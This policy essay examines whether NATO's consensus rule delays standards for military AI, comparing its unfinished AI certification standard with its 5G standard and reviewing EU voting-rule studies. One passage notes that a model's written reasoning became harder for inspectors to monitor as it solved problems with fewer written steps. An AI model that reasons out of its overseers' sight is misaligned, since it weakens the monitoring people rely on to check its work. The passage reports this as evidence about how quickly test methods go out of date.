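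Yet little in the American memorandum's public text suggests that Washington intends to lead in this sense. It calls for AI systems that work together across American agencies but does not mention NATO, and it mentions allies only once, in an instruction to work with them on threats from foreign AI. Its list of required qualities overlaps only partly with NATO's six principles. Both include lawfulness, accountability, reliability and human control, but the memorandum omits NATO's principle that people should be able to understand an AI application and trace how it works.

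The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, objected on other grounds, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the promises on constitutional rights and privacy were lip service.

### Followers and the leader's politics

In the testing example, ally B accepted A's method because it was worth 6 to B, while keeping its own was worth 2. If A later rewrites the method to suit itself, and the new version is worth only 1 to B, B would do better alone. But B had no vote on the change, and by then it may have trained its staff and bought its software around A's method, making it expensive to leave. A follower is therefore relying on the leader's future governments as well as on the current text.

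Three analysts at the International Centre for Defence and Security in Tallinn, ICDS (2026), write that European allies assumed American policy would stay within the consensus behind NATO's AI strategy, and that the weapons they bought from the United States would continue to comply with the agreed principles. Instead, the analysts argue, the second Trump administration, driven by competition with China, "cast aside many of the concerns" on which the strategy rested. They see a cultural gap between Washington, which puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, and Europeans, who do not treat speed as an end in itself and concentrate on making AI safe, transparent and accountable.

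The change was visible in February 2026 at the third international summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain. The United States had endorsed the documents from the first two summits. This time 35 of the 85 countries present signed, but the United States and China did not.

Supporters of lead nations can reply that consensus did not constrain the Americans either, since agreeing to NATO's principles in 2021 did not stop a later president from changing course. But the veto protected the text itself, because Washington cannot amend the principles without the other 31 allies. The Innovation Fund can still apply them, and European armed forces can still build on them. If the allies had instead promised to follow whatever rules the Pentagon set, their own standard would have changed in January 2026 without anyone asking them.

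This suggests copying a leader's text at a fixed date instead of automatically following the leader's changes. NATO could adopt the American testing methods of 2026 as a standard and decide for itself whether to take up the 2027 revision. This would be slower than following automatically, because each major change would need a new round of ratification, and the two versions would drift apart if the Americans revised theirs every year.

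Letting a European group lead on standards would not end Europe's deeper dependence on American AI. The ICDS analysts want European allies to be able to use AI in defence, above all advanced models, without the United States, and to build a complete European AI industry. They call for faster adoption, provided it is safe and countries coordinate. A European group could lead on standards in the meantime, as the Innovation Fund shows that two dozen allies can act without Washington. But it would be asking American companies to meet its tests, and its main leverage would be the size of its orders.

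## How fast a standard for AI has to be

The four positions on the veto assume different deadlines. Critics of consensus tend to compare its speed with the release of new AI models every few weeks. Its defenders can point to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, which are five years old and still in use. Advocates of majority voting care a great deal about changing existing rules, while lead nations are best at producing the first ones. A two-year procedure may be too slow for one of these jobs and fast enough for another, depending on how soon the text goes out of date.

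### How fast AI is changing

The research group Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems that can take a specialist several days. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) reported that the best model solved 6.3% of them in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% in March 2026 (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 97.6% that September. In about 14 months, a test that the best models had almost entirely failed became nearly useless for telling them apart. A NATO standard that needed 18 months of drafting and six of ratification would have taken ten months longer than that.

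New models arrive faster still. On Epoch AI's index of capability, which combines many tests, five models in turn set a new record between December 2025 and June 2026. The first four each held it for 28 to 56 days, or 45 on average. The ten working days of NATO's final silence procedure would take up about a third of that average. Counts of releases can mislead, though. In the newsletter post *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) found that seven leading companies together released a flagship model every eight days in the first half of 2026, but attributed much of the acceleration to more companies joining in. Anthropic alone averaged one every 29 days and OpenAI one every 35.

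A third measure, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months and reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. During a two-year standards procedure, task length would grow about elevenfold at the older rate and about a hundredfold, to roughly two years of human work, at the newer one.

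Armed forces would probably see much less change than that. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from the tests were 33 times those OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times those Google saw. If that also holds for military work, a standard for how people use AI can last much longer than the test scores suggest.

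### How long each kind of standard lasts

For example, the allies could agree on five kinds of rule for software that picks out vehicles in drone video, and each would go out of date for a different reason. The lifetimes here are rough estimates based on the evidence in this section, since nobody seems to have measured them.

| Kind of standard | Example | What makes it out of date | Rough useful life |
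|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | A named commander answers for every strike | A change in political aims | 10 years or more |
| Management process | An officer signs off each new version of the software | New versions arrive faster than anyone can check them | 5 to 8 years |
| Data format or interface | Every detection carries a position, a time and a confidence score | A new kind of system whose output doesn't fit | 3 to 6 years |
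| Test method | Testers run the software on 5,000 images and count its mistakes | Nearly every product passes, or the enemy changes its camouflage | 1 to 2 years |
| Numerical threshold | Stricter checks apply to systems above a set capability score | Ordinary systems reach the score | 6 to 18 months |

Principles for AI last because they rarely refer to a particular technology. NATO agreed its six principles more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and the NATO Innovation Fund still screens companies against them. The change in American policy in 2025 damaged them more than any new model has.

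A management process also includes little detail about the technology, but it does rely on new versions arriving at a manageable pace. An officer who can properly examine two new versions a year will probably start signing without reading if one arrives every month.

Formats need updating at an intermediate pace. Software that marks vehicles produces a short list of detections, which one record can hold. An AI agent that plans a reconnaissance flight may take hundreds of steps, and a log designed for detections would have no fields for them.

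The best evidence of how fast a standard for AI has to change comes from test methods, because several have visibly become outdated. METR introduced its set of tasks in March 2025 and replaced it in January 2026. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the tasks were too short to measure the strongest models. METR added much longer tasks in November. METR specialises in the subject and needed nobody else's consent to change its tests, but it still had to update them twice in 20 months.

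Thresholds become outdated fastest when they depend on how capable the best systems are. If an alliance set one just above today's best model to catch only exceptional systems, a new model would cross it in about 45 days at the recent pace. Epoch AI calculated that the best freely downloadable models have trailed the leaders by four months on average since January 2026, so almost anyone could get a system above the threshold within half a year. The scores used to set the threshold can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates its whole index as it adds models and tests. Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points.

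A threshold that describes a dangerous ability in words should last longer. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra met it. Other models will presumably reach that level too, but the ability will be just as dangerous then. A minimum standard of performance also lasts. If software must find 95% of vehicles, better models make the rule easy to meet without making it wrong.

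### Three cycles to compare

The mobile industry is the usual model for writing standards faster. Its standards body, 3GPP, issues specifications in numbered releases. According to the dates in 3GPP's *Releases*, the last few are 13 to 24 months apart, and the two most recent gaps are 18 months each, counting a release due in June 2027. techUK's *The 18-Month Train* (2026), by a former British official who worked on NATO's 5G standard (STANAG 5665), compares a release to a train that leaves on time, with unfinished work waiting for the next one.

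3GPP completes a release every 18 months, although each one takes longer than that, because it starts the next release before finishing the last. For the 5G part of Release 20, it froze the description of what the new features should do in June 2025 and expects to freeze the final code in June 2027, according to the slides *3GPP Release 20* (Jain and Chen, 2026). That is two years, about as long as the NATO example.

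NATO could publish new editions of a standard more often without drafting any of them faster. If each edition took 24 months and a working group started a new one every 12, the allies would get a new text every year. Each text would still reflect engineering choices made two years earlier. That delay is fine for a data format but a problem for a set of test images.

The other two cycles are NATO's own: its target of bringing new products into service within 24 months, which a NATO official described to UK Defence Journal as realistic, and its default review of each standard every five years. This is roughly how they match the five kinds of rule:

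| Kind of standard | New release every 18 months | Ready within 24 months | Review every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Faster than necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Management process | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Data format or interface | Yes | Yes | Sometimes too late |
| Test method | The procedure, but not the images | Only just | No |
| Numerical threshold | Rarely | No | No |

A procedure is fast enough if the standard still has enough useful life left when it comes into force. A data format that lasts four years would have two years left after a 24-month procedure. Test images that a working group chose at the start of the same procedure, and that lasted 14 months, would stop being useful ten months before the allies published the test. Cutting the procedure to six months would leave eight months of use.

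The 24-month target also concerns buying, and a buyer needs the test method before signing the contract, so the method has to be ready before the 24 months are up. If the allies started writing it when they started buying, it would not be ready until the product was finished.

### The risk of standardising too early

A standard can also come too soon, and FrontierMath is again a good example. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its problems, but many were still wrong. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and human review of the results raised the total to 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and deleted 12 on 12 June. These changes affected 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

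If an alliance had adopted the first version as its common test in 2025, every member would have been marking correct answers wrong. Epoch AI published its corrections a month after announcing the problem. NATO would probably need a new round of ratification to make such a correction.

How a test is run can matter as much as its questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when OpenAI ran it with two settings changed. Under the standard set-up it scored 62.7%, as Buntz (2026) reported in R&D World. If a standard specified the puzzles but not the settings, two allies could get very different results from the same model. But fixing the settings too early might mean that tests keep understating what a model can do, which is worse when they are meant to reveal dangers.

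Sometimes a method stops working because models start to work differently. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a standard that had inspectors read this reasoning for signs of trouble might look sensible. But OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that the length of task Astra can do without writing down any reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work. The same research team had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

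Allies that share a poor method may find it hard to abandon. Suppose two allies use the same test, which is worth 6 to each of them. A better test would be worth 9 to each if both adopted it, but an ally that switched alone would get only 2 because it could no longer compare results. Neither wants to go first, so they may stay with the worse test even though both would gain by switching together. This favours alliances, because a committee can arrange for everyone to switch on the same day.

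An expiry date would also help. If a test method lapsed after two years unless the allies renewed it, they would avoid the trap Scharpf described, in which a single government can keep an outdated method in force. But renewal would require consensus, so one government could end a test that the other 31 still wanted.

### Changing the annex and leaving the agreement alone

The usual remedy is to put the parts that age quickly into an annex that a smaller body can update, as NATO's committees already can with minor changes. 3GPP separates new functions from corrections more explicitly. After it freezes a release, nobody may add functions, but engineers keep correcting the text for at least two years. The middle part of each document's version number rises with every technical change, so users can compare version numbers to see whether two suppliers are working from the same text.

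The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. More models pass this threshold as companies spend more on training. The Commission can change the figure by a "delegated act", which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time. This resembles NATO's silence procedure, except that the Council needs a qualified majority to object, so one government cannot stop the change.

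However, changing an annex can change how demanding a standard is. If a committee swaps easy test images for hard ones, the test becomes harder to pass even though the pass mark stays the same, and a government whose supplier then fails will object that it was not consulted. One way to limit such disputes is to define the pass mark relative to a stable benchmark, for example by requiring the software to miss no more vehicles than trained soldiers do on the same images. Harder images would then lower both scores. The allies would have to agree on the principle only once, and the committee could change the images as often as it liked.

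The allies could also agree in advance on what triggers an update. For example, the committee could be required to replace the images once any product finds 98% of the vehicles. That rule would work however fast AI moved, whereas a fixed review date depends on a forecast, and recent forecasts have done badly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected in January that by the end of the year the longest software task a model could complete half the time would be about 24 hours. By early March the estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from five, though with a very wide margin of error.

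People who can write good tests are still needed. METR asked AI models to design new tests, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, a large part of the 30 days that the Pentagon allows for getting a new model into use.

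### Evidence that would settle the question

The allies could get the most direct evidence by putting the same 20 products through last year's test method and this year's, and counting how many pass one and fail the other. If none do, last year's method is still good enough, however many models have come out since, but if six do, the allies waited too long to update it. Repeating this every year would replace the estimated lifetimes above with measured ones, and would add little to the testing that armed forces have to do anyway.

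NATO could also use its own records to work out, for each technical standard, how long the text lasted before somebody reported a serious fault and how long the correction took. Epoch AI's month is a demanding benchmark for the correction time, but even rough averages would show whether the delay lies in noticing faults or in agreeing on how to fix them.

It would be harder to find out how fast AI itself will change. METR estimated in November 2026 that progress on Anthropic's internal index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Governments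 would need to see that kind of evidence themselves to know how long their standards will last, and a company has good commercial reasons not to show it to 32 governments.

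## Is it the veto that takes the time? NATO's record on AI and on 5G

NATO began work on a certification standard for AI in February 2023, and 46 months later it does not appear to have published one. It began work on a standard for military 5G networks in February 2024 and issued it 24 months later. The veto alone cannot explain the difference, because any ally could have blocked either text, and only the 5G standard also needed ratification by governments.

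### Five years of AI strategies

NATO adopted its first AI strategy, which included six Principles of Responsible Use, in October 2021. The allies agreed that military AI should be lawful and reliable, among other things, but not on how to check whether a particular system was. A year later, defence ministers agreed to set up the Data and AI Review Board to work that out. NATO announced that the board's first task was to write a "user-friendly" certification standard with quality controls.

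| Date | Step | Months since the step before |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | First AI strategy, with the six principles | |
| October 2022 | Defence ministers agree to set up the Review Board | 12 |
| February 2023 | The Board starts work on the certification standard | 4 |
| December 2023 | Deadline for the standard | 10 |
| July 2024 | Revised AI strategy | 7 |
| October 2024 | A Pentagon official mentions an unpublished NATO toolkit | 3 |
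| January 2026 | Digital strategy calls for faster use of AI | 15 |

Each ally nominates one member of the Board, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil society group. The members who met on 7 February 2023 to start work on the standard included lawyers, engineers, military personnel and ethics experts (NATO, 2023). Finland and Sweden, which had not yet joined the alliance, also had seats, so 32 countries could take part.

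They planned a process standard, which covers how people build and check a system, not how well it performs. For the software that picks out vehicles in drone video, a process standard might require the team to record where its training images came from and who approved each version, but it would not set how many vehicles the software must find.

The standard would not have bound any government. In the Board's founding document, NATO required only its own headquarters, commands and agencies (the NATO Enterprise) to comply, and allies could use the Board's products if they wished. NATO also told the Board not to raise "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI. If Buchanan and Tullock were right that members bargain less hard when less is at stake, the standard should have been easy to agree on.

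On 28 November 2023, a month before the deadline, David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, told reporters that the alliance still expected to finish on time, according to C4ISRNET. He also said the allies would review the 2021 strategy the following year, partly to cover generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code.

The allies agreed the revised strategy in July 2024, less than eight months after van Weel spoke. It distinguishes AI built for one task from general-purpose models, whose risks are different. It has nine outcomes instead of six. One is an alliance-wide system for testing AI, which would use centres linked to DIANA, NATO's innovation accelerator. Another is "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and other tools.

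But the published text does not mention the Board's certification standard, which was seven months late by then. NATO wrote that it needed to understand the existing certification bodies better and to develop a "baseline recommendation" of good practice, so the work seems to have been at an early stage.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 covers all of NATO's digital services, and AI is one subject among many. One of its principles is that the use of AI "shall be promoted and accelerated, with consideration for" the Principles of Responsible Use. This is weaker than the allies' 2021 commitment that their AI applications would be "in accordance with" those principles. But the allies also list "adhering to principles of responsible use" among their priorities in the strategy, so the weaker phrase may be loose drafting rather than a change of policy.

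NATO presents its digital strategy as advice to the allies that becomes mandatory when they join a shared network for a NATO-led operation. An ally that brings AI tools to such a network must therefore take the principles into account, but NATO seems not to have published a method for showing that an ally has done so.

So the allies managed to agree by consensus on a strategy, a board, a revised strategy and a digital strategy within a little over four years, but they did not get the one document with instructions for project teams.

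### What became of the certification standard

In late October 2024 Matthew K. Johnson, the Pentagon's director for responsible AI, told a conference that his team had "co-developed a version of the toolkit with NATO". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency* describes the American toolkit, which the Pentagon put online in November 2023, as an interactive checklist that takes managers through the laws, ethics and good practice that apply to an AI project. For the NATO version, the Pentagon and NATO matched the checklist to NATO's own principles. Johnson said this version was not public.

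The toolkit looks like at least part of what the Board was supposed to deliver. The founding document lists the certification standard as one product of a line of work on "toolkits", and both were meant to turn the principles into practical steps. But Johnson did not call the toolkit a certification standard, and the two differ because a manager can fill in a checklist alone, whereas a certificate normally means somebody else has checked the answers.

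NATO may also have finished a separate standard and kept it internal, or given up on writing one. Most likely, the toolkit took the standard's place, although nobody at NATO seems to have said so publicly.

The catalogue of NATO standards that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published in August 2026 is consistent with this. None of its STANAGs numbered 4774 to 7239 has artificial intelligence in its title, though they include many of the alliance's recent texts on data, communications and intelligence. (The "AI" in the title of STANAG 7234 stands for airspace integration.) This suggests that the allies have not agreed on a STANAG for AI, but it is weak evidence about the Board's standard, because a document for NATO's own staff might not appear in a list of STANAGs.

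The same catalogue includes a related recommendation on dependability, STANREC 4174, which NATO reissued in June 2025. It refers readers to civilian standards on software quality, including a 2023 edition of an ISO standard. An ally could apply these standards to AI software, but they cover software in general.

If the toolkit did replace the standard, lead nations deserve some credit. The Pentagon wrote a checklist for itself, and NATO had its own version within a year. Johnson hoped that such alignment would let countries accept each other's approvals, so that a model certified in one might not have to repeat the whole process in another.

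However, NATO said in 2023 that it wanted to help "industries and institutions across the Alliance", and a start-up cannot design its product around a checklist it cannot read. NATO also took its text from the United States, whose policy on military AI changed in 2025. That change cannot explain the missed deadline, which passed more than a year earlier, and in 2023 the American government was actively promoting responsible AI among its allies. But the change could help to explain why nobody has published a standard since.

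### A 5G standard in two years

NATO does not belong to 3GPP, the mobile industry's standards body. In C4ISRNET's *NATO wants a say in 5G standardization talks*, Antonio Calderon, then interim chief technology officer of NATO's communications agency, spoke hypothetically of a NATO 5G standard. His example was two allies on a naval exercise whose equipment could communicate securely without a base station.

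The fullest account of how NATO then got such a standard is the techUK article, whose author took part and now works in industry. In October 2023, people from NATO, national governments and technology companies met at the headquarters of the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps in Britain. They wanted to know whether NATO could take up new technology at the pace of commercial releases. In February 2024 they set up a NATO project on wireless standards. Its leaders acted as go-betweens for 3GPP's engineers, national governments and NATO's Digital Policy Committee, and aimed to replace 20-year cycles with 18-month ones.

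They did not design a military version of 5G. Most of their work was profiling, which works like this:

1. 3GPP's specifications leave many features optional, so that operators can build different kinds of network from the same text.
2. Two armies could therefore buy equipment that follows the specifications and still fail to connect, for example because one relies on a security option that the other has switched off.
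3. A profile goes through the options and settles them. It lists the features that every network must have and the settings that it must use.
4. A network that follows the profile still follows the commercial specifications, so armed forces can buy equipment with the same chips as everybody else's.

The project's members decided against adding special military layers, which would have made equipment more expensive and slower to update. Some governments worried that a global standard would make them lose control of their networks. Under the profile, each country can run its own network and choose its own suppliers, as long as its equipment can connect to its allies' equipment.

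NATO's own documents confirm parts of this account. In early 2025 Allied Command Transformation asked companies for ways to connect ships to shore wirelessly. Its questionnaire referred to STANAG 5030, a 1995 standard for low-frequency radio. One company complained that many of the standards mentioned did not apply to 3GPP's technology. In its reply of 25 April, published as *RFI-ACT-SACT-25-25-Next Generation Wireless* (2025), the command agreed that no STANAG for such technology existed yet. It said that STANAG 5665 was "currently in development" and that 3GPP's own standards were "more than enough for the time being". NATO still had to define how to deploy and configure the technology for its own purposes.

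According to the Ukrainian catalogue, NATO promulgated STANAG 5665, *Cellular Communications for Defence*, on 11 February 2026. The techUK article dates its ratification to the same month. NATO normally ratifies a standard before promulgating it, so enough allies had probably replied by late January, before the final silence period of ten working days. The number of allies that ratified it, and any reservations they made, do not seem to be public.

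These documents confirm the subject and the dates of the later steps. The only source for the October 2023 meeting and the story of engineers overcoming a slow bureaucracy is one participant, who has reason to present the project as a success and to recommend that governments work more closely with industry.

The dates put a rough limit on how much delay the veto could have caused. If "in development" meant that the engineers were still drafting in April 2025, drafting took at least 14 of the 24 months. The other nine and a half months covered the rest of the drafting, ratification and the silence procedure, so delay by governments in that period could account for at most about 40% of the total. An objector could also have slowed the earlier drafting, since working groups look for consensus too, but the techUK account mentions no such case.

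The project was fast partly because it left things out. Its members are still working on satellite links and on direct communication between devices where there is no working base station. The second is close to what Calderon wanted for ships. The project also took 24 months, a little longer than the 18 it aimed for. If NATO now keeps to the 18-month cycle, it will issue the next edition around August 2027.

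### Strategy after the standard

In June 2026, four months after NATO issued the 5G standard, defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first strategy for next-generation communication networks. NATO published a summary on 18 November. The strategy covers 5G, 6G, satellite communications, optical links and digital radio, and is meant to speed up testing and adoption, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO publishes first Alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks* (2026). Finland and Sweden jointly lead a range where companies can test equipment in realistic military conditions.

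NATO (2026) describes these networks as vital to its deterrence and defence, partly because they can connect counter-drone systems to sensors and improve commanders' AI tools. The ministers' endorsement shows that the engineers' work had political support at the highest levels, but it came after the standard, so it cannot have prompted that work. NATO is still preparing a roadmap for carrying out the strategy (also reported in *NATO accelerates adoption of 5G, 6G to counter cyber and hybrid threats*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

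NATO ministers agreed on an AI strategy first and set up a board a year later, which then had to turn broad principles into a standard. With 5G, the engineers had something that worked before ministers set out what they wanted from it. This may have helped the 5G standard, because nobody had to translate ministers' wording into technical terms. Starting with the engineering would be risky as a general rule for AI, though, because engineers would then decide how much human control a weapon needs.

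### What differed

| | AI certification standard | 5G standard (STANAG 5665) |
|---|---|---|
| Work began | February 2023 | February 2024 |
| Result | No published standard after 46 months | Issued after 24 months |
| Starting text | Six principles, plus good practice from elsewhere | 3GPP's specifications |
| What it covers | How an organisation builds and checks AI | How networks and devices connect |
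| Obvious test of success | None | An ally's device connects or it does not |
| Whom it would bind | NATO's own bodies | Allies that ratify it |
| Could one ally stop it? | Yes | Yes |

NATO probably moved faster on 5G than on AI mainly because a civilian 5G standard already existed. 3GPP's engineers had spent years arguing over it, and the allies could choose from the results. In early 2023 there was nothing comparable for AI. The EU's experience supports this explanation, since its standard on quality management for AI took more than three years even though no country had a veto. An AI process standard can therefore start slowly without a unanimity rule.

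A clear interface also made agreement easier. If a Dutch radio cannot join a Polish network, the failure is obvious and engineers can look for the fault. No experiment can settle whether a project team has shown enough "responsibility", so people can disagree about it for years. NATO has standardised some automated functions where machines have to work together safely. It issued STANAG 7239, on automated air-to-air refuelling, in the same month as its first AI strategy, and a third edition of STANAG 4811, on how drones detect and avoid other aircraft, in August 2025. These dates don't show how long the allies took to agree. Both standards cover situations in which a mistake could cause a collision.

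It is less clear that involving engineers made the difference, because the Review Board had engineers too. Their employers' incentives may have mattered more. Nokia says in *The new command edge* (2025), an article it sponsored in Defense News, that it chairs the NATO Cellular Communications Syndicate and helps to shape NATO's network standards. A supplier can expect a common 5G standard to bring it more customers, so it has a reason to pay for its engineers' time. An AI certificate is mostly a cost for a supplier until buyers insist on it. One drawback of the 5G arrangement is that companies that sell commercial equipment are unlikely to conclude that allies need something else.

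Political sensitivity does not clearly separate the two cases, because 5G was also contentious. Allies disagreed about whether to allow Chinese equipment in their civilian networks. *Supply Chain and Network Security for Military 5G Networks*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Estonia that works with NATO, treated consensus on the risks from particular vendors as something the allies still had to build. The consultancy Strand Consult estimated that 59% of the equipment in Germany's 5G radio networks came from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to Telco Magazine's *German 5G Networks Tied to China Raise NATO Fears*.

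The 5G project could set this dispute aside because its profile specifies how equipment must connect and leaves each government to decide whom to buy from. The ministers dealt with untrusted vendors later, in the strategy. That separation is much harder for a standard on responsible AI, which has to answer the disputed questions, such as who must approve a new version of a targeting system and how well that person must understand it.

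The speed of change in AI may also explain the delay. ChatGPT came out after ministers had agreed to set up the Board but before the Board started on the standard. By the end of 2023 NATO was planning to rewrite its whole strategy to take account of generative AI, and the Board may have decided to wait. But a process standard should go out of date slowly, so this better explains a delay of months than one of three years.

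### How much two cases can settle

NATO set a useful standard for 5G in two years, although any ally could have refused it. This disproves the strongest version of the complaint about the veto, that it stops NATO from setting useful standards for fast-moving technologies in a reasonable time. An earlier critic would probably have predicted failure, given the quarrels over Chinese suppliers.

The veto may still slow or weaken standards. The 5G project's founders chose a subject on which they thought they could succeed, so its record is better evidence of NATO at its best than of how a typical standard fares. With majority voting, the project might have finished sooner or set stricter requirements. And if a government disliked the draft AI standard in late 2023, the Board might have stopped work without any formal objection, which outsiders could not have distinguished from a staff shortage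 or a change of plan.

The two cases differ in at least five ways, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. A third case would help, and NATO could create one with fairly little effort. The EU's quality-management standard for AI has existed since the summer of 2026. The allies could ask a small project to profile it for military use, much as the 5G project profiled 3GPP's specifications, and leave the disputed questions about weapons to ministers. If they had a STANAG by the end of 2028, it would probably mean that the lack of a civilian text had held up the Review Board. If they again produced nothing, even with a good text to work from, the critics of consensus would have a much stronger case.

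NATO could also explain the missed 2023 deadline by saying whether the Board ran out of time, chose the American toolkit instead or failed to agree. It could do this without naming any government.

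## What studies of voting rules and speed have found

Two NATO standards are too few to separate the effect of the veto from the other differences between them. Researchers on the EU can compare thousands of laws, because some need unanimity, others need only a qualified majority, and the dates on which the Commission proposed each law and the Council adopted it are public. Most of their studies find that proposals pass faster when a qualified majority is enough, but estimates of how much faster range from almost nothing to nearly five times.

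### Measuring a wait that has not ended

Suppose the Commission makes ten proposals under each voting rule and a researcher follows them for three years. Under majority voting, the Council adopts all ten, each after ten months. Under unanimity, it adopts four, each after eight months, and the other six are still pending when the study ends. A researcher who averaged the times for adopted laws only would conclude that unanimity was faster.

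Survival analysis avoids this mistake. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a treatment when some are still alive at the end of the study. For laws, it estimates the hazard rate, which is how likely the Council is to adopt a proposal at each moment if it has not adopted it already. If the Council adopts 20 of 100 proposals in the first month, the rate for that month is 20%. If it adopts 20 of the remaining 80 in the second month, the rate rises to 25%. The six proposals still pending after three years also count, because each adds 36 months in which the Council could have adopted it.

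A higher hazard rate shortens the wait, but not by the same percentage. At a steady rate of 10% a month, the average wait is ten months. If the rate rises by 125%, to 22.5%, the average wait falls by 56%, to about four and a half months.

### Large effects before 2000

*Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union* (Schulz and König, 2000) gives the largest estimate of how much unanimity slows decisions. It tracked 5,183 proposals for binding laws that the Commission made between 1984 and 1994 until the end of 1995, by which time the Council had decided 3,708. The median wait was 156 days. After controlling for policy area, type of law and year, proposals that needed unanimity took 4.8 times as long as those that needed a majority. At that rate, a proposal that would take five months under majority voting would take two years under unanimity.

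Giving the European Parliament a formal role made EU decision-making take 3.9 times as long. Directives, which set a goal and leave each country to change its own law, took 81% longer than regulations and decisions, which need no national law.

Schulz and König plotted hazard rates, the rates at which pending proposals were decided, before allowing for other influences. The rate was much higher under majority voting for the first 300 days and about the same under both rules after that, so a proposal that had been stuck for a year had poor prospects under either. Perhaps majority voting mainly speeds up proposals that few governments object to.

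*In the Shadow of the Vote?* (Golub 1999) studied 1,141 proposals for directives from 1974 to 1995. It left out regulations because many are routine, such as the yearly updates of farm prices. In 1974–79, directives under majority voting took 74% less time than those under unanimity, close to the 79% that Schulz and König's figure implies. From 1979 onwards, the difference was only 13%.

Golub attributed the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became Britain's prime minister in 1979 and fought the other governments over the budget. But the model's Thatcher variable marks every proposal from 1979 on, including those made after she left office in 1990, so it would also pick up anything else that changed in those years.

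Golub also found that the treaty reforms of 1987 and 1993 did not make directives faster overall, although they extended majority voting. The reforms also gave Parliament more say, through two new procedures that lengthened the wait by 147% and 174%. After 1993, directives under majority voting slowed by a further 91% even without those procedures, but this estimate is statistically weak and loses significance in the two other versions of the model. Golub suggested that a "veto culture" had grown up, in which governments avoided outvoting one another even where the treaty let them.

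König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, extended the data to 9,131 proposals from 1984 to 1998 and estimated how much governments disagreed. It used the election manifestos of ruling parties to place each government, then took the distance between the two most extreme. Majority voting again sped up decisions (one sentence in the results gives the opposite effect, but the abstract and conclusion are clear), while Parliament slowed them modestly. In farm, trade and internal-market policy, decisions took longer when the distance between governments was larger. Outside the main market-related fields, they took slightly less time when it was larger. Defence is more like those other fields than like farm prices, so a NATO planner could not safely assume that wider political differences will mean slower standards.

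### A dispute about methods

In the same year Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that all four earlier studies using the technique had flaws too serious for anyone to rely on their conclusions. The dispute was partly over what to assume about how the hazard rate changes as a proposal ages, and partly over how to treat voting rules that change while a proposal is pending. A proposal from 1985, for example, might need unanimity at first and only a majority after July 1987. Using a revised model of 1,669 directives from 1968 to 1998, Golub still found that majority voting had sped up the most important types of law throughout the EU's history, while Parliament's new powers and extreme differences between governments had slowed them down.

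König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, replied that directives were not the only important laws. The Council's agenda separates items ministers approve without debate from those they still need to discuss. Between July 1987 and October 1993, ministers had to discuss 27% of directives and 16% of regulations, but between 1995 and 1999 they discussed only 10% of directives and 17% of regulations. Choosing directives is therefore not a reliable way to pick out contentious laws.

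König compared five studies, three by Golub and two from König's side of the dispute, and found they agreed that majority voting speeds decisions up and Parliament slows them down. It is less clear when the gain from majority voting arrives. König quotes another paper, published in 2007 by Golub and Bernard Steunenberg, on laws that combined majority voting with a second reading in Parliament. For the first eight months, the delay from Parliament outweighed the gain from majority voting. The two effects cancelled out for the next eight months, and after 16 months majority voting had the stronger effect.

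### The threat of a vote

All these studies record the voting rule that the treaty prescribed for each proposal, not whether ministers actually voted. Many historians think the prescribed rule meant little before 1987. In 1966, after a French boycott of Council meetings, the governments agreed to the Luxembourg Compromise, in which France insisted that when a country's "very important interests" were at stake, talks must continue until everyone agreed. On the usual account, every government then had a veto in practice, even where the treaty allowed a majority vote.

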